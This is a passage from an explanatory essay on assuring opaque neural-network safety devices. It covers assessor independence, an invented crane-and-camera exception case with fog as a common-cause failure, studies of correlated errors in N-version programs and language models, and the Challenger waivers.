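If 15% of the faults are invisible to the standard tests that both assessors use, and each assessor misses another 5% by chance, together they would still miss just over 15%, so the second assessor would add little. The same common-cause problem arises when two neural networks learn from the same images.

Because the field is small, assessors are more likely to share blind spots. Brundage and colleagues recommend a larger and more varied pool of assessors, and several independently selected teams at the highest assurance level. They also want standard procedures so that people can compare audits, but such procedures conflict somewhat with variety. This conflict is easier to manage if the standards fix what an audit must report and let each assessor choose some of the tests. For an obstacle detector, one team could use the network's weights to attack it while another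 collected new pictures along the railway.

### What if the client chooses the assessor?

A supplier can look for a lenient assessor. Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe product. If a supplier hires five, whose errors are independent, and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

Registering each assessment before it starts and publishing every result would expose this practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms for the same purpose.

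An assessor may also soften its findings to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which received $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting. To reduce such conflicts, they recommend that:

- payment should never depend on the result
- audit firms should avoid relying heavily on one client and should separate auditing from consulting
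- lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company they assess
- staff should wait for a period before moving between auditors and audited companies.

These rules leave the client in charge of the assessor's future work and access. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay the assessor instead. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate findings. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence about how well these alternatives work and do not yet recommend one.

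Government assessors do not depend on suppliers' fees, but they can face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says staff at the US government's centre for AI safety were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) says the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it.

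Who should choose the assessor is also unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to obtain it. The operator, rather than the supplier, could pay for the assessment, but an operator that has already planned its plant around the product also wants a favourable answer. If a regulator assigned the assessor and a common fund paid for the assessment, neither company could reward a lenient assessor with another contract. The supplier could still control what the assessor saw, unless the regulator also had the power to require access.

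## What would a defensible exception look like on paper?

An operator who wants an exception has to show, in a single argument, that testing, monitors, limits on authority and outside assessment together give enough protection. The following case is invented, including all its figures.

A steel yard has an automated crane, and lorry drivers sometimes walk into its path. The yard wants to buy a camera unit whose neural network detects people and stops the crane. The vendor withholds the weights and the training data, but agrees to freeze the version, report known faults and let an assessor read its test records.

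A demand occurs whenever somebody is in the path of the moving crane, about ten times a year. The target is at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands, or one in 1,000 years. The vendor's secrecy does not justify an exception, so the yard first looks for ways to do without this network. A fence would block the only road to the loading bay. A conventional laser scanner can stop the crane, but it fails on one demand in 100. Another vendor offers full access to its network, but that network misses four people in 300 trials.

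The yard's engineers then run 3,000 trials of the first network, matched to the yard's usual mix of weather, light, clothing and posture. The network never fails, which supports a figure of one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule. This is ten times short of the target, so the yard adds the laser scanner as a second way to stop the crane. If the two devices fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

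This would beat the target by a factor of ten.

### What fog does to the calculation

Fog hides people from cameras and also scatters laser light. The correct calculation therefore multiplies the network's failure rate by the chance that the scanner fails *when the network has failed*. If that chance is 20%, the result is

1/1,000 × 1/5 = 1/5,000,

and the yard misses its target by a factor of two.

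Fog can have this effect even if it is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 demands occur in fog.

| | In fog | In clear weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Network failures | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Scanner failures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both fail | 2 | 0.03 | about 2 |

In this example, the devices fail independently within each kind of weather. The scanner misses half the people in fog, so it misses two of the four that the network misses. Nearly all the joint failures come from 1% of the demands.

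The 3,000 trials would not have revealed the problem. Only about 30 of them would have taken place in fog, and 30 successes are too few to support a claimed failure rate below one in ten. If all ten of the network's failures occurred in fog, the scanner would miss five of the same people, and the joint figure would be one in 2,000. The engineers also cannot calculate the 20% from their trials, because the network never failed in them, so they have to test both devices in artificial fog.

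### Why separate safeguards fail together

Fog is a common cause, a single condition that defeats several safeguards at once. Other common causes include a shared power supply, a technician who adjusts both devices wrongly, and a mistake that two design teams make separately. Engineers can install two power supplies, but preventing two teams from making the same mistake is harder.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separate teams avoid each other's mistakes. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version then ran on a million random test cases.

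Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding errors made borderline cases come out wrong.

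Supporters of the method disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and had concluded only that using several versions may help less than the multiplication suggests, not that it never helps.

A recent repetition with AI supports them on both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entry test, and two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

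Using several programs still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, however, the vote would have failed less than once in a million tests:

3 × (387/1,000,000)² ≈ 0.00000045.

The real improvement was threefold, and the independence assumption would have promised one of more than 800-fold.

### Would a second neural network be better than the scanner?

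The yard might consider replacing the laser scanner with a second camera network, since the scanner fails ten times as often as the first network. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, give a formula for this case. If two networks each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

chance that both fail ≈ ρp + p².

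A correlation of zero means that one network's failures don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of one means that they always fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise letters and everyday objects. Pairs that shared training data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Using separate training data reduced the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network design made almost no difference.

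With a correlation of 0.6, two networks that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together about once in 1,700. A network paired with the cruder scanner would fail together with it once in 5,000, even with the fog problem, because most of the scanner's failures have different causes from the network's. The networks in the experiment were much less accurate than the yard's, so their correlation is only a rough guide.

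Design differences mattered more in a study of road scenes. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran several object detectors in a driving simulator. YOLOv8n got 19% of the objects in an average image wrong, counting missed objects and false detections. YOLOv8n and an older detector from the same family both got the same 16% wrong. When YOLOv8n was paired with FCOS, which has a different design, the figure fell to 8%. Running YOLOv8n on images from five cameras still left 10%.

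Language models share mistakes too, so an operator who uses one model to check another may miss errors that both make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more mistakes, so choosing better models may reduce the diversity of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

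It is unclear how much a buyer gains by choosing models from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families barely reduced shared error. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found strong correlations among most of its models, but a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Even that would be too high for the crane. With the yard's figures, a correlation of 0.03 between the network and the scanner would use up the whole allowance, and the fog example corresponds to about 0.06.

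Proving such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Suppose two devices each fail once in 100 demands and must fail together no more than once in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues' formula gives about 27,000 paired tests to show that the correlation is low enough, compared with 30,000 to test the pair directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability. ONR says that demonstrating independence between two complex computer systems in a nuclear plant "remains an open question".

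The yard therefore has to look for particular shared causes and deal with each one.

### How the yard can meet its target

The yard's first application should fail, because one in 5,000 is not good enough. The yard can then change the operating limits or the design.

The simplest limit is to stop the crane in fog, which a visibility meter could do automatically. Without the foggy demands, the example leaves 0.03 joint failures in 9,900 demands, or about one in 330,000. The yard should still claim only its target of one in 10,000, because low sun, heavy rain or dirt might also defeat both devices. To meet that target, the scanner has to stop the crane in at least nine of every ten cases that the network misses.

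On these figures, the yard would still meet its target if the meter missed up to 48% of the foggy demands. But the meter is optical, so the dirt that covers the camera might cover it too, and somebody has to check it regularly.

If the yard cannot afford to stop in fog, it could add a radar, which fog hardly affects. If the radar failed in one in ten of the cases that defeat both other devices, the joint figure would be

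1/5,000 × 1/10 = 1/50,000.

Thirty successful radar trials in such conditions would support the one-in-ten figure. The radar would also cause more needless stops.

The yard chooses the fog limit. Its engineers still have to check that the scanner catches nine in ten of the network's other misses. They provoke 30 network failures with glare, rain, dirty lenses and unusual postures, and the scanner stops the crane every time. This supports the claim if the provoked failures resemble natural ones, and the record should state that assumption.

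### What the controls replace

| What inspection would have shown | Control that replaces it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which people and conditions the training data covered | 3,000 trials matched to the yard, with extra trials in rare conditions | Conditions that nobody thought to try |
| Why the network misses some people | The scanner and the fog limit, which work without an explanation | Other causes that defeat both devices |
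| Whether the unit has unwanted functions | A connection that can stop the crane but never start or steer it | The unit can still fail to stop the crane, or stop it too often |
| How the vendor found and corrected faults | An outside assessor's review of the vendor's test records and fault reports | Anything the vendor did not record or disclose |
| What an update changes | A fixed version, checked by digital fingerprint, and new trials before any update | Known faults remain until the new trials are complete |

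The second row contains the most serious gap. Without the weights and training data, the engineers have to guess where the network is weak. An assessor who had them might have noticed that the network was trained on few pictures taken in rain, and the engineers could then have tested the scanner more thoroughly in those conditions.

### What the record must contain

The yard's record might read as follows:

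- Hazard: the crane hits a person in its path. There are about ten demands a year, and the target is at most one dangerous failure in 10,000.
- Alternatives tried: the fence, the scanner alone and the second vendor's network, with the date and result of each attempt.
- Evidence: the 3,000 trials, the scanner's failure records, the tests in fog and other difficult conditions, and the assessor's full report, including unfavourable results.
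- Residual risk: up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. Shared causes other than fog remain unmeasured.
- Accountable owner: the yard's director, by name, who has the authority and the budget to stop using the crane. Somebody else approves the exception.
- Fixed version: the software's digital fingerprint, the camera and lens, their mounting height, and the visibility at which the crane stops.
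- Expiry date: 12 months after approval. A human driver then takes over unless the approver has renewed the exception.
- Withdrawal: the driver takes over at once if the network misses a person, the software or cameras change, the visibility meter fails, the vendor reports a relevant fault, or the post of owner falls vacant.

The record should include the reasons for doubt as well as the reasons for approval. Bloomfield and colleagues call reasons for doubt "defeaters" and distinguish two kinds. Some, such as a video of a person both devices missed, suggest that a claim is false. Others, such as a shortage of trials in rain, weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false. Recording both kinds lets an approver see which doubts the yard has answered and which it has accepted without an answer.

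ONR also expects nuclear operators to explain why further measures are not reasonably practicable. The yard would have to explain, for example, why it did not buy the radar as well. It cannot assume that the camera unit's self-checks will find every fault, since ONR tells its inspectors to reject any claim of 100% fault detection.

The owner can choose withdrawal triggers by calculating how surprising each event would be. If the network really fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the chance that it misses anybody in a year of ten demands is at most

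1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

A single miss is therefore good reason to doubt the claim, even if the scanner stopped the crane and nobody was hurt. The scanner has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a year, so one failure calls for an investigation. The chance of two failures in a year is only about 0.4%, so a second should end the exception.

The yard can compare the two devices to find cases where one misses a person, but not cases where both do. In the tests described in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a comparison exposed only between one-third and two-fifths of the better reader's mistakes. The yard should therefore also send a dummy across the crane's path every week. If the network had started missing 5% of people, 52 such tests would have a 93% chance of revealing it. They would probably not reveal a rise in the miss rate from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

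### Which findings should lead to refusal?

The approver should refuse the exception if the yard can remove the hazard, if a component that people can inspect meets the target, or if the crane has no safe fallback. If the yard has dismissed its last crane driver, it cannot withdraw the exception without closing, so the expiry date has little effect.

The approver should also refuse a vendor who will not freeze the version or report faults. Without fault reports, the yard could keep relying on a network the vendor knows is defective.

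The exception also depends on the trial results. If the network had failed once in the 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about one in 640. The scanner would then have to catch 94% of the network's misses instead of 90%, and the yard's 30 provoked failures would no longer be enough to show that it could. Repairing the network would mean starting the trials again.

The hardest case is a shared cause of failure that the engineers know about but cannot detect or limit. If sunlight at a certain angle could blind both devices without warning, and no affordable sensor could detect that condition, the approver should refuse the exception, however well the network performs at other times.

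### How exceptions become routine

Critics of exceptions argue that each one makes the next easier to approve, until people forget the original rule. The waivers before the Challenger accident are a well-known example.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. In 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring in a joint might not work as a backup for the first. Its rules required a backup for a part this critical, so in 1983 it waived the requirement and kept flying. In 1985 engineers found that hot gas had burned through one first ring and damaged the second. Managers formally restricted further launches, but the booster project's manager then waived the restriction for every launch that followed. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed in cold weather and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

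The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that the waivers seemed to have come at the expense of safety and that no system had required all levels of management to consider them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the wider pattern the "normalization of deviance". Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, the people in charge became more willing to accept the damage.

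Those safe returns were weak evidence. The shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last, and by the 3/n rule, 24 successes only support a claim that the failure rate is below one in eight. Likewise, a year without an accident is almost no reason to renew the crane's exception, because it adds only about ten demands to the 3,000 trials and lowers the supported failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,003.

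Small relaxations can also add up. Suppose the yard finds the fog limit inconvenient, and each annual renewal lets the crane work through another 10% of the foggy demands. Each change looks minor compared with the year before, but after the fifth, the crane is working through half of them, more than the 48% the target allows.

Several safeguards can slow this drift:

- The exception ends automatically, so that the owner has to argue for renewal and nobody has to argue for withdrawal.
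- The approver compares each renewal with the original target and limits, not with last year's.
- A renewal requires new evidence, and a second renewal goes to somebody more senior who did not approve the first.
- The company keeps a register of all its exceptions and adds up their risks. Fifty exceptions that each allow one death in 1,000 years together allow one every 20 years.

If an exception still seems justified after several renewals, its supporters should propose a change to the rule itself. Other experts can then examine the evidence, and later applicants will face the same published conditions. The Article 39 route for European vehicles already works this way.

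To keep withdrawal of the system practical, the yard should also retain a trained driver and have them operate the crane by hand one day a month. People can evade all of these safeguards by changing what they call the system, as the Department of Homeland Security showed when it went back to listing a tool already in use as a pilot.
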